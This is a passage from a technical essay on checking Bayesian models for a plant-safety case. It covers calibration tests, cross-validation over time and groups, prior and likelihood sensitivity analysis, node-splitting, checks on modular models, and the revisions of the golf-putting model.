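Only PIET-C keeps its false-alarm rate on target throughout. POT-C and PRIT-C are too lenient when the model is very flexible, because sorting and counting reintroduce the dependence, but they still detect many wrong models. With 50 groups of five observations, the new tests generally had more power than two existing methods that compute PIT values from individual posterior draws. PIET-C did far better than the others when a normal model was fitted to heavy-tailed data. The new tests also did well in the case closest to the plant's, a hierarchical Poisson model fitted to negative binomial counts. However, their power fell to zero when the real tails were lighter than the model's. This failure is less dangerous in a safety case than missing heavier tails, because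 a model with overly heavy tails exaggerates the extremes.

Tesso and Vehtari recommend POT-C as the default and PIET-C for checking the tails. The plant's engineers should run both, though if the model is calibrated, an observed value would fall in the top 0.01% of its predictive distribution only about once in 27 years.

A calibrated model can also predict poorly. In the sleep study, the simplest model ignored all differences between people and still looked reasonably calibrated, though it scored about 80 below the best normal model. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated in the same way. For the roach data, both the negative binomial model and its zero-inflated version passed LOO-PIT, but their scores differed by 22.9, with a standard error of 6.9. A plot of how often the traps caught any roaches, against the predicted probability, showed where the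 plain version was slightly off.

### Leave out the future, or a whole group

When one day is left out at random, the model predicts it using data from both earlier and later days. The AI scheduler will never have the later data. When it plans for Tuesday, it has no data from Wednesday. This makes no difference if the days are unrelated, but a worn batch of parts can raise the fault rate for weeks, and then the days on either side reveal much of the left-out day's fault rate.

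Suppose the state of the machines on one day has a correlation of 0.9 with their state on the next. Predicting a day from the days before and after it leaves an error variance of 10% of the total. Predicting it from the past alone leaves 19%, and forecasting 30 days ahead leaves 99.8%. An engineer who used leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) to judge a model for monthly planning would be testing it on the first of these problems, which is far easier than forecasting a month ahead.

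Leave-future-out cross-validation fits the model to the records up to day t, scores its predictions over the same horizon the scheduler plans for, then moves t forward and repeats. PSIS can avoid most of the refits here too. Adding a new day multiplies the posterior by that day's likelihood, so each draw gets the weight p(y_new | θ) instead of its inverse. The modeller reuses the old draws and refits only when Pareto k exceeds the limit. The model has little data to learn from at first, so the early scores may reflect that shortage more than any flaw in the model.

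With grouped data, the choice of test also depends on whether the predictions are for known groups or new ones. Suppose the operator has 20 plants, whose typical rates vary around 2 faults a day with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. A hierarchical model gives each plant its own rate. After 100 days of records, the engineers know a typical plant's rate to within about 14%, and leaving out one day hardly changes that. LOO therefore tests predictions for another day at a known plant. For a twenty-first plant, the engineers know only that the rate probably lies between 0.75 and 5.3 faults a day. Testing that prediction requires leave-group-out cross-validation, which removes all the records of one plant at a time.

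Removing a whole group usually shifts its parameters too far for importance sampling, as with the apartment intercepts, where every group had one member. Modellers must then refit the model for each group, or for a few batches of whole groups, unless they can integrate out the group's own parameters numerically. The result may also be much less certain than one would expect from the number of observations. For example, 20 plants with 100 days each provide 2,000 daily counts, but only 20 tests of how well the model predicts a new plant.

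## Change the assumptions and see whether the safety conclusion moves

The negative binomial and the rival model with good and bad days fit the plant's records about equally well, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of four. An engineer who reported only one estimate would be hiding its dependence on a choice of model that the records don't determine. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller replaces an assumption with another that a competent colleague could defend, recomputes the answer, and reports how much it changed.

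The quantity to track as assumptions change is the probability named in the safety specification. A new assumption can push that probability over the limit without changing any parameter's posterior mean.

### A hundred days without a breakdown

Suppose the plant has run for 100 days without a common-cause breakdown, which in reality B causes about 20 faults in a day. Two engineers estimate the daily probability of such a breakdown. With a beta(a, b) prior, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + 100).

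The first engineer claims no prior knowledge and uses the uniform prior, beta(1, 1). Her posterior mean is 1/102, or about 1%. The second has seen similar plants run for years with few breakdowns and uses beta(1, 999), with a mean of 1/1,000. His posterior mean is 1/1,100, or about 0.09%.

Both engineers have the same data, and the earlier checks give no reason to reject either prior. Box's P is 1 for both because no number of breakdowns is more probable than zero under either prior. The real record is also unsurprising under both posteriors, since 50% of simulated 100-day records contain no breakdowns under the first and 92% under the second. Leave-one-out cross-validation favours the second engineer's model by 0.9, but a record without breakdowns always favours the prior with the lower expected number of breakdowns.

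Neither figure meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. A beta(1, b) prior would bring the posterior mean below that limit only if b were above 9,899, which amounts to assuming 27 years without an event before the records began. The engineers' risk estimates differ by a factor of 11, but they agree that they cannot show the plant is safe.

### The same mean with a different tail

A prior matters less as records accumulate, but the choice of likelihood continues to matter. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes a fast way to vary priors and notes that the conclusions still depend on the chosen likelihood. For the plant, the engineers can compare four likelihoods. In the last one, the logarithm of each day's fault rate follows a normal distribution.

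| Likelihood | Mean | Variance | Ten or more faults | Twenty or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 2 | 2 | 0.0000465 | under 1 in a billion |
| Good and bad days | 2 | 4 | 0.0014 | under 1 in a billion |
| Negative binomial | 2 | 4 | 0.0059 | 0.00001 |
| Poisson with a lognormal rate | 2 | 4 | 0.0074 | 0.00013 |

All four models predict an average of 2 faults a day. The three with extra variance all exceed the limit for days with ten or more faults, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which of them is right. But if the crew could handle 19 faults and the same limit applied to days with twenty or more, the negative binomial would meet it by a factor of nearly ten, while the lognormal version would exceed it. A hundred days of records would not be enough to tell which of the two is right. In reality A, where the negative binomial is true, its expected elpd advantage over the lognormal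 version is only about 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.8.

The modeller can also change a likelihood gradually. *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses* (2017) contaminates the likelihood by an adjustable amount and maps how the posterior changes with that amount and with the width of the prior. The plant's engineers could assume that a share c of days are breakdowns and that the rest follow a Poisson distribution with a rate of 2. The risk is then c + (1 − c) × 0.0000465, which reaches the limit when c is 0.0000535, or one breakdown in 51 years.

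*Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to sensitivity analysis in causal inference, mostly uses a series of fixed values for the uncertain quantity. It also describes giving that quantity a prior and averaging over it. The fixed values are more useful for a safety case because an auditor can see at which value the safety conclusion changes and judge whether the plant's actual value is on the safe side of it.

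### Power-scaling

Refitting a large model for every alternative takes a lot of computing. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a Python library that uses neural networks for inference, gets round this by training one network on many priors or models, with the choice among them as an extra input. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, reuse the MCMC draws from a single fit. They raise either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1:

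p(θ)^α × p(y | θ)  or  p(θ) × p(y | θ)^α

A power above 1 strengthens that component and a power below 1 weakens it. Doubling the power on a normal prior divides its standard deviation by √2, and doubling the power on the likelihood has about the same effect as observing all the data twice. The procedure is:

1. Fit the model once and keep the draws.
2. To scale the prior, give each draw θ_s the weight p(θ_s)^(α−1). To scale the likelihood, use p(y | θ_s)^(α−1).
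3. Recompute the posterior, or any quantity of interest, from the weighted draws.
4. Measure how far it moved.

The weights are this simple because the component that stays the same cancels. The Pareto smoothing used for cross-validation stabilises them, and a high Pareto k again warns of an unreliable estimate. In the R package priorsense, the *powerscale-sensitivity* function uses powers of 0.99 and 1.01 by default. The Stan program only has to record two numbers for each draw, here for the second engineer's breakdown model:

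```stan
generated quantities {
  real lprior = beta_lpdf(p | 1, 999);              // log prior
  real log_lik = binomial_lpmf(breakdowns | D, p);  // log likelihood
}
```

Kallioinen and colleagues measure the distance between the cumulative distributions of the original and reweighted posteriors, on a scale from 0 to 1, and report how fast it grows per doubling of α. They treat a rate of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, a rate of 0.05 corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

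If the data are informative, the posterior should be highly sensitive to the likelihood and only slightly sensitive to the prior. High sensitivity to both suggests prior-data conflict, which we tested for formally in the earlier section. High sensitivity to the prior alone suggests the data are weak compared with the prior.

| Quantity and prior | Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Usual reading |
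|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown probability, beta(1, 999) | 0.38 | 0.04 | weak data |
| Breakdown probability, uniform | 0 | 0.41 | data dominate |
| Wrist coefficient, normal(0, 1) | 0.12 | 0.09 | conflict |
| Wrist coefficient, rescaled prior | 0.00 | 0.08 | data dominate |

The wrist coefficient comes from a regression that predicts body fat from thirteen easy measurements. Kallioinen and colleagues gave every coefficient a normal(0, 1) prior, which had looked reasonable in prior predictive checks, and nothing in the posterior looked odd. Power-scaling flagged only the wrist coefficient. Strengthening the prior moved it towards zero, and strengthening the likelihood moved it away. Wrist circumference has a variance of 0.83, compared with 102.65 for the abdomen, so the same prior was loose for the abdomen coefficient but tight for the wrist coefficient. When they scaled each prior to the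 spread of its measurement, the wrist coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86 and the conflict between the prior and the data disappeared.

The second engineer's breakdown model fits the weak-data pattern. Doubling the power on his prior turns beta(1, 999) into beta(1, 1997) and nearly halves the posterior mean, from 0.00091 to 0.00048. Doubling the power on the likelihood lowers it only to 0.00083. Kallioinen and colleagues describe almost the same case, with a rate believed to be near 1 in 1,000 and 100 observations without an event. Rare events often cause this problem. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) applied power-scaling to a model of psychiatric inpatients and found high sensitivity for people with few or no recorded events when it fitted each person separately.

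The first engineer's model shows the ideal pattern, but the pattern is misleading. A uniform prior raised to any power is still uniform, so its measured sensitivity is always zero, even though replacing it with beta(1, 999) would change the answer by a factor of 11. Even with other priors, power-scaling tests only small changes. In a model of ear infections in children, it flagged an unreasonable prior on the variation between patients but showed no sensitivity in the treatment effects. Those effects did change when Kallioinen and colleagues refitted the model with better priors. They also warn against adjusting priors repeatedly until the diagnostic no longer flags a problem.

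The advice for complex models is to check predictions or other quantities of interest, because individual parameters can be sensitive to the assumptions without affecting the result. The plant's engineers should therefore compute the probability of ten or more faults for each draw and reweight those probabilities.

### Sets of priors

Power-scaling is what *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) calls a local method, because it looks at small changes around one model. Global methods in robust Bayesian analysis define a whole set of priors and find the highest and lowest answers in it. A common choice is the ε-contamination set:

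(1 − ε) × original prior + ε × q, for every q in some class

Here ε is the amount of doubt about the original prior. Suppose a third engineer is so confident in the power supply that he uses beta(1, 19999). After 100 quiet days his posterior mean is 0.00005, half the limit, so the plant passes. The auditor keeps 90% of the weight on that prior and puts the other 10% on a different prior, q. If q is uniform, the posterior mean rises only to 0.00006, because a uniform prior gives 100 quiet days a probability of just 1% and so loses most of its weight. The worst q puts all its probability near one breakdown in 100 days. That rate is high enough to raise the posterior mean substantially, but 100 quiet days would still happen about a third of the time. The posterior mean is then 0.00044, and the plant fails. If ε is 1% instead of 10%, the worst case is 0.000087, and the plant still passes.

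The auditor has to limit the set of priors, because including every possible prior would allow any answer between 0 and 1. The worst prior also depends on the records. After 1,000 quiet days, it would be concentrated near a rate of one breakdown in 1,000 days. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) describes this dependence as inherent in the classical form of the analysis, and notes that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness. These bounds are still useful in a safety case, because if every prior in the set passes, nobody needs to settle which one is best.

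### Posteriors that allow for a slightly wrong model

An ordinary posterior treats the records as draws from the model itself. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume only that the records are close to data that the model generated. They measure closeness by relative entropy, another name for Kullback–Leibler divergence, and give the permitted distance an exponential prior with mean 1/m. With n observations, the resulting coarsened posterior is approximately

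p(θ) × p(y | θ)^ζ, where ζ = 1/(1 + n/m)

This resembles power-scaling, except that the power ζ falls as data accumulate. The posterior behaves as if there were nζ observations, which never exceeds m, so it does not keep concentrating on a wrong answer as n grows.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether a success probability is exactly 0.5, when small faults in the experiment might shift the average by about 0.02. That tolerance gives m = 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. If successes occur at a rate of 0.51, the ordinary posterior probability of 0.5 eventually becomes small, while the coarsened one stays high. At 0.56, well beyond the tolerance, both become small.

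For the plant, the method corrects only part of the error. Reality A is 0.135 nats from the Poisson model in relative entropy, and setting the tolerance to match gives an m of about 7.4. A thousand days of records then count as about seven, and the estimated probability of a ten-fault day rises from 0.000047 to 0.00016. This is above the limit, so the safety proof correctly fails. The new estimate is still too low by a factor of 36, because coarsening widens the uncertainty about the Poisson rate but averages only over Poisson distributions.

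The tolerance is also hard to choose. Relative entropy measures the fit of the whole distribution. Reality B is only about 0.02 nats from the Poisson model by this measure, yet the model understates reality B's risk by a factor of more than 20. According to *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023), too much tolerance makes the intervals too wide when the model is approximately right.

### Drop a few observations

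A conclusion may also depend on a few observations. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse the conclusion. Refitting without each possible set of four observations out of 400 would take over a billion fits, or more than 33 years at one second each. Instead, they compute how the result changes as each observation's weight falls slightly below 1. They add up the largest effects until the total predicts a reversal, then remove those observations and refit once to confirm it.

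One of their examples is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Without one particular household, the estimate was +0.40. Without 15 households, it was +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which would count as a statistically significant gain. A Bayesian hierarchical model of seven such trials, with a likelihood designed for heavy-tailed profits, was also sensitive to removing data.

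Such a reversal doesn't prove the model is wrong. Broderick and colleagues show that it can happen with a correct model and any amount of data if the effect is small compared with the noise. They suggest treating a fragile result as less likely to hold in a slightly different population. That caution is reasonable for a plant whose conditions next year will differ from last year's.

On the 100-day record from reality A, the engineers can remove the three worst days, with seven, eight and nine faults. A negative binomial matched to the mean and variance then gives a ten-fault day a probability of 0.0011 instead of 0.0047. The estimate falls by three-quarters but is still 11 times the limit, so the verdict doesn't change. It would be more worrying if bad days were missing from the record, perhaps because the power failure that stopped the machines also stopped the fault counter. Removing data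 can't reveal that, so the engineers would have to add hypothetical breakdown days and see how many it takes to change the verdict.

### Alternatives that nobody wrote down

Sensitivity analysis covers only the alternatives that someone has proposed. Suppose the plant is in reality B, has had 200 faults and no breakdowns in 100 days, and nobody has thought of a common cause. With the Poisson model and the gamma(4, 2) prior, the probability of a ten-fault day is 0.000053. Raising the prior or the likelihood to the power 0.5 or 2 keeps it between about 0.00005 and 0.00006. Every version meets the specification, so the engineers could truthfully report that their conclusion is robust to all the changes they tried.

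The true probability is 0.00105. Including a share c of breakdown days in the model would have revealed the danger, since one breakdown in 51 years is enough to reach the limit, but someone has to think of the breakdown first. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of alternatives as well as the range of answers, and have people who know the power supply, the building and the maintenance history add to the list.

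## Check a large model piece by piece

A full world model of the plant would contain the fault model and other modules for the fault counter, the repair crew, the power supply and the order book. Most of the checks so far compare the whole program's output with the records. A large program can pass these checks even when two of its modules are wrong, if their errors cancel.

Suppose the machines actually average 3 faults a day, but the counter randomly misses a third of them. The engineers' program assumes an average of 2 faults a day and a counter that logs everything. Randomly dropping a third of the events from a Poisson process leaves another Poisson process, so the logged counts have exactly the same distribution in the program as in reality. No test statistic, plot or cross-validation score computed from the log can therefore reveal the program's error. But the crew has to repair every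 fault, logged or not, and at a rate of 3 a day the probability of ten or more in a day is 0.0011, about 24 times the figure in the proof.

When a check on the whole output fails, it doesn't show which module caused the failure. Too many busy days in the log could mean that the fault rate varies, that the counter sometimes logs a fault twice, or that the crew's repairs don't last. To find out, the engineers can test the modules separately, for instance by triggering a few dozen known faults and seeing how many the counter logs.

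### The same plants or new ones

A hierarchical model already has two parts that need separate checks. In the operator's model of 20 plants, the first level describes the daily counts at a plant with a given fault rate. The second level describes how the rates differ between plants, using a normal distribution for the log rates. A posterior predictive check can keep each plant's fitted rate and simulate new days at the same plants. It can also keep only the fitted mean and spread of the log rates, draw 20 new rates, and simulate days at 20 new plants.

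Suppose 19 of the 20 plants have rates around 2 faults a day, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, but the twentieth has old wiring and averages 16. The test statistic is the highest plant average over 100 days. If we simulate new data for the same plants, the p-value is about 0.5, because the model gives the twentieth plant its own rate and its 1,600 recorded faults put that rate very close to 16. Almost any second-level distribution would therefore pass this check.

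With new plants, the p-value drops to about 0.08. The evidence is still weak because the odd plant has raised the estimated spread from 0.5 to 0.67, which makes it look less odd. The error matters to an operator planning a twenty-first plant. The fitted distribution gives the new plant a 1 in 200 chance of a rate above 16, even though one of the existing 20 plants already has about that rate.

Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, measured how often such checks detect a wrong second level. They simulated groups of eight observations whose true means came from a skewed distribution, and fitted a model that assumed normally distributed means. Their statistic was the largest group average. They compared three checks, one with the same groups, one with new groups drawn using point estimates of the mean and spread, and one that first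 removes the statistic's information from the posterior:

p(θ | y without T) ∝ p(θ | y) / p(T | θ)

The table gives the share of 1,000 data sets in which each check had a p-value of 0.05 or less.

| True distribution of group means | Groups | Same groups | New groups | Information in T removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Exponential | 10 | 0% | 6% | 20% |
| Gumbel | 5 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
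| Gumbel | 10 | 0% | 7% | 31% |
| Lognormal | 5 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Lognormal | 10 | 0% | 6% | 42% |

The same-groups check never rejected the wrong model. Its p-values bunched around 0.5 when the model was correct, even with 200 groups. The third check's p-values were close to uniform with as few as five groups. But with five groups it detected the exponential distribution in only 8% of data sets, barely above its false-alarm rate, because five averages give little information about the shape of a distribution.

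Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, objected that posterior predictive checking never required keeping the same groups. He and his co-authors had recommended new groups for hierarchical models in 1996, and he suspected that using new groups explained why the second check did better than the first. He also thought that averaging over the mean and spread would be better than using point estimates. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) replied in *Rejoinder* that they had only set out to choose the right distribution for comparison, and they welcomed the discussants' points about other aspects of model checking.

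Gelman is right that a check on the second level should simulate new groups, but in the table that check did little better than chance at the 5% level. It did better at the looser 20% level, rejecting the wrong model in 23% to 38% of the data sets with ten groups. An extreme group, like the plant with old wiring, inflates the estimated spread, and the third check corrects for much of that.

The difference also showed up in real data on open-heart operations on children under one at 12 English hospitals between 1991 and 1995. The Bristol Royal Infirmary had the highest death rate, which Bayarri and Castellanos used as the statistic. They found a p-value of 0.23 with the same hospitals, 0.03 with new ones, and less than 0.005 after removing the statistic's information.

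### Node-splitting

The statisticians Marshall and Spiegelhalter proposed a more direct comparison, which estimates one group's parameter from that group alone and again from all the others. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, extended it to any quantity that two parts of a model both inform. A diagram of a model draws each quantity as a node, hence the name node-splitting. The procedure is:

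1. Choose a quantity θ and make two copies of it, θ_a and θ_b.
2. Divide the data and the rest of the model between the copies, so that no observation informs both.
3. Fit the two parts separately. If a copy has lost its prior, give it one that adds as little information as possible.
4. Subtract draws of one copy from draws of the other, on a scale such as the logarithm where the difference is roughly symmetric: δ = log θ_a − log θ_b.
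5. Compute the conflict p-value, c = 2 × min(Pr(δ > 0), Pr(δ < 0)). A value near 0 means that the parts disagree.

For the plant with old wiring, the data from the other 19 plants predict a rate around 2, but the plant's own records give 16. The conflict p-value is about 0.0008, or 0.015 after multiplying by 20, the number of possible comparisons. Leave-group-out cross-validation makes the same prediction but scores it instead of testing it. Node-splitting also identifies the odd group. In the hospital data, the one-sided conflict p-value was below 0.005 for Bristol and at least 0.17 for every other hospital.

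Presanis and colleagues applied the method to the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic in England. Nobody could count the infections directly, so the model combined several sources. The researchers split it at the number of people with symptoms. One part estimated this number from blood tests for past infection and a prior for the proportion of infections that cause symptoms. The other part used official estimates based on visits to doctors, and data on hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths. The researchers already knew that the official estimates were too low, so they used a one-sided p-value.

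In the children's age groups, the p-value was below 0.1, which they took as evidence of conflict. They found no conflict among adults, but they had so few adult blood samples that the first part's estimate was compatible with almost anything. A high p-value is therefore less informative than a low one, because it may only mean that one part has little data.

The full model had fitted the data despite the conflict by moving the proportion of infections with symptoms to an implausibly low value. This is the same kind of compensation as in the fault counter example. The engineers can look for it by comparing each module's parameters before and after joining the modules.

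Node-splitting can also narrow down the source of a problem. In a model of HIV among women at prenatal clinics, Presanis and colleagues compared each of 12 data sources with the other 11. The two that stood out were the data on the share of women who inject drugs and the data on HIV prevalence among those women.

Each split requires refitting the model, and testing many splits produces false alarms. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) adjusts the estimated conflicts for the number of comparisons. Presanis and colleagues suggest splitting first where the model fits badly, but their influenza model shows that this can miss a conflict.

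### Testing quantities that nobody records

Some assumptions concern quantities that never appear in the data, such as each day's underlying fault rate. Statisticians call these latent variables. Seth, Murray and Williams (2017), in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, test them with the argument behind simulation-based calibration. If the model generated the records, then a single posterior draw of the latent variables has the same distribution as a draw from their prior. One draw says little by itself, but a model often has many latent variables with the same prior, which the modeller can pool:

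1. Fit the model and keep one posterior draw of all its unknowns.
2. Pool the latent variables that the model treats as independent and identically distributed.
3. Test whether the pooled values look like independent draws from the assumed distribution, using the shared parameters from the same posterior draw.

The modeller doesn't have to invent a test statistic for the data or simulate new data. Seth and colleagues apply the method to factor analysis, linear dynamical systems and Gaussian processes, all of which have many latent variables.

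The plant's negative binomial model is equivalent to a Poisson model whose rate is drawn independently each day from a gamma distribution. If worn parts really give successive days' rates a correlation of 0.9, the posterior draws of those rates will have a correlation of about 0.23. For independent draws, the correlation would be within about 0.2 of zero in 95% of 100-day records, so the check has roughly an even chance of detecting the problem. An ordinary check on the daily counts would work better, because their correlation is 0.45. The check on the rates is weaker because one day's count gives little information about that day's rate, so about half the value of each posterior draw comes from the prior. Latent checks are more useful where the data determine the latent variables well.

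In *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025) combine this idea with node-splitting. They fit the rest of the model first, then fit the suspect part once for each draw of the shared parameters. The modeller chooses an assumption to relax, such as the spread of a distribution, and computes how fast the log density of the part's latent variables changes as that assumption is relaxed slightly. Simulating from the original assumption shows how large this rate of change should be. Yang and colleagues use two methods to combine the p-values from many draws, one of which is related to the Cauchy combination in Tesso and Vehtari.

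In a simulation with five groups, one shifted to a mean of 15, this Cauchy-type combination gave 0.020 for the shifted group and node-splitting gave 0.057. With a shift to 20, the values were 0.003 and 0.004. Yang and colleagues say the example isn't meant to show that their method is generally better. The method's advantage was clearer for the pandemic's third wave, where node-splitting was hard to apply because the separate parts had too little data and their posteriors had several peaks. It gave its lowest values for the intensive care data, with 0.058 for people over 65. This could reflect a conflict between data sources or an unsuitable prior, and the check alone can't distinguish between the two.

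### Cutting off a doubtful module

The engineers may still need both parts after finding a conflict between them. Suppose they estimate the fault rate from 100 days of records and from repair invoices, but the module that guesses which invoices were for faults is doubtful. If the records alone give 2 faults a day, the invoices alone give 3, and the two sources have equal weight, an ordinary fit gives about 2.5. That estimate then affects every other module that uses the rate.

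A cut prevents this by letting information flow in only one direction. Let φ be the fault rate, z the trusted records, θ the doubtful module's own parameters and y the invoices:

ordinary fit: p(φ | z, y) × p(θ | φ, y)
cut: p(φ | z) × p(θ | φ, y)

The invoice module still uses the fault rate but can no longer change it. The engineers fit the rate to the records, draw values from its posterior, and fit the invoice module separately for each value.

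A cut can also help with node-splitting, which blocks information in both directions. In a model of the growth of 30 rats, Presanis and colleagues wanted to compare each rat's growth curve with the curve predicted from the others. Five weighings of one rat could hardly determine the measurement error variance, so they cut the link from that rat's data to the variance and split only the growth curve. One rat stood out, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.006 from two versions of the test.

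If the invoice module is correct, cutting it discards half the information about the fault rate and raises the rate's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.14. A cut distribution is also generally not the posterior of any single model, so the usual rank argument for simulation-based calibration does not apply to the doubtful module's parameters.

The worst outcome is cutting off the wrong module. If the counter misses a third of the faults, as in the first example, the invoices' figure of 3 is right and the cut preserves the error in the records. The engineers should therefore try to explain the disagreement before cutting anything.

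### Parts that pass in a whole that fails

Suppose every module has passed its own checks. Two sensors watch for overheating, and each one fails in 1% of trials. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in 1 trial in 10,000. If half of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a lost power feed, both fail in about 1 trial in 200.

Each sensor tested alone fails 1% of the time, whether the sensors are independent or share the cause. In 1,000 joint trials, the engineers should expect 0.1 double failures if the sensors are independent and 5 if they share the cause. With the shared cause, the chance of seeing no double failures is only 0.7%, so joint testing would almost certainly expose it. A rarer shared cause is harder to find. If it accounts for one failure in 20, the double-failure rate is still six times the independent rate, but more than half of all runs of 1,000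 trials would contain no double failures.

A fault tree breaks an accident down into combinations of component failures, and an engineer then multiplies the probabilities of the failures that must happen together. Dalrymple and colleagues use a fault-tree argument that assumes these failures are independent. The multiplication is valid if they are, but checking each component separately provides no evidence of independence. In the sensor example, assuming independence makes the risk look 50 times smaller than it is.

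Both of the plant's alternative realities can go undetected in the same way. Suppose the plant has 20 identical machines, each averaging 0.1 faults a day. In reality A, bad days raise every machine's fault rate at once. In reality B, a breakdown adds about one fault to each machine's record.

| | Faults per day, one machine | Variance divided by mean, one machine | Variance divided by mean, whole plant |
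|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson model | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reality A | 0.1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Reality B | 0.101 | 1.00 | about 1.15 |

Even with 1,000 days of records, the ratio for a single machine has a standard deviation of 0.045 under the Poisson model, so a ratio of 1.05 would look normal. Nearly all the extra variance in reality A comes from machines having bad days together. Checking the modules therefore can't replace checking the whole model, because an engineer who checked the 20 machines one at a time would probably pass them all, while the variance check on the plant's total rejects the model after 100 days.

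The engineers also need to test the connections between modules. They should record the modules' behaviour at the same times, so that they can compare the rate at which two modules fail at once with the product of their separate failure rates. They should also run each module on the inputs that its neighbour actually generates. A repair module that has passed its tests on days with up to nine faults may give absurd results when the fault module sends it twenty. Two modules can also use the same name for different quantities. For example, one may count logged faults while the other needs actual faults.

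Another mistake is to pass on a single estimate instead of the whole posterior. With only 20 faults recorded in 10 days, a module given a rate of exactly 2 faults per day would calculate the probability of a ten-fault day as 0.0000465. Averaging over the posterior gives 0.000128, which is above the limit.

There is little evidence on how well these methods work for world models assembled from many modules. The HIV model had 12 data sources, and the largest simulation by Yang and colleagues had 30 groups. Neither study tested whether modules that had passed separate checks made a sound model once joined.

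Testing every combination of modules soon becomes impractical. A world model with 50 modules has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 61 false alarms even if every pair were sound. A fault tree can help engineers choose what to test, because it lists the combinations of failures that would violate the specification. Those are the combinations to test jointly before multiplying the probabilities of the individual failures.

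## Revise the model and count what the revisions cost

When the plant's Poisson model failed the variance check, the engineers replaced it with a negative binomial. They chose the replacement after seeing the records, then used the same records to estimate its parameters and compute the risk. Modellers have to work this way because nobody can list every flaw in advance, but the resulting posterior doesn't account for how the model was chosen.

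### A model of golf putts

Gelman and colleagues illustrate revision with the success rate of professional golfers' putts. Their first data set covered distances up to about 20 feet. They started with a logistic regression, the standard curve for yes-or-no outcomes, where x is the distance in feet:

Pr(success) = logit⁻¹(2.23 − 0.26x)

This curve fitted poorly, so they derived another from geometry. If the ball has radius r and the hole has radius R, a putt can be off line by at most arcsin((R − r)/x), which is 0.61 degrees at 10 feet. If golfers' errors in angle follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then

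Pr(success) = 2Φ(arcsin((R − r)/x) / σ) − 1

The estimate of σ was 1.53 degrees, with a standard error of 0.02. The geometric model fitted much better than the logistic model, with one parameter fewer. In the output printed in *Model building and expansion* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2019), the log probability of the data is nearly 100 higher under the geometric model.

Several years later, the business school professor Mark Broadie supplied a much larger data set, with putts from up to 75 feet. The geometric model predicted too many successes beyond 20 feet. At 50 feet it gives a 6.4% chance of success, while the version that eventually fitted gives 2.7%. The logistic curve would have done far worse, with about 0.002%. According to *Golf example now a Stan case study* (2019), Broadie thought the case showed the difference between a "purely fitting exercise" and building a model from first principles.

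The first data set had no long putts, so no check on it could have measured the error at 50 feet. The small standard error didn't reveal it either. New data are the strongest test of a model because the modellers can't have adjusted the model to fit them. These data were an especially hard test because they came from distances the model had never been fitted to.

### The repairs

A putt also has to be hit hard enough. Broadie assumed that golfers aim one foot past the hole, that the ball drops if it would otherwise have rolled at most three feet past, and that the error in distance is proportional to the distance aimed. The probability of success is then the earlier formula multiplied by

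Φ(2 / ((x + 1)σ_d)) − Φ(−1 / ((x + 1)σ_d))

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the relative error in distance. This is the model whose chains failed to converge in the earlier discussion of failed fits. Gelman and Vehtari later found better starting values, and the chains then converged without a warning, but the curve still missed the data at middle distances. The better starting values had removed the symptom without repairing the model.

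The first repair was an independent error term for each distance. It required a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, and the original case study on Stan's website calls it "a hack". Gelman tried to keep the binomial and add the error on the logit scale, but the chains failed again. Gelman (2022) reports the solution in *Hierarchical model golf putting success!*. After a reader pointed out that the model needed a success probability very close to 1 for the shortest putts, Gelman multiplied every probability by 1 − ε, where ε is the chance of missing for some reason other than the modelled errors in angle and distance.

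The table shows what five versions of the model predict at their estimated parameter values. The last column gives the predicted number of misses out of 183,020 putts from about one foot. The actual number was 121.

| Model | Angle error | Distance error | Success at 20 feet | Success at 50 feet | Misses from one foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle only, first data set | 1.53° | none | 16% | 6.4% | 6 |
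| Angle and distance | 0.76° | 14% | 12% | 2.1% | a few dozen |
| With an error term for each distance | 1.02° | 8% | 14% | 2.7% | 0 |
| With ε = 0.0013 | 1.03° | 8% | 14% | 2.7% | about 240 |
| With ε = 0.0006 and Broadie's one and three feet estimated | 0.86° | 13% | 15% | 2.9% | about 115 |

The version with the error term predicts the success rate to within half a percentage point at most distances. An error that size is excellent for a golf coach, but it is 50 times the probability that the plant's specification allows. The same version predicts essentially no misses from one foot, where there were 121. The error term hides this discrepancy because 121 misses are only 0.07% of the putts.

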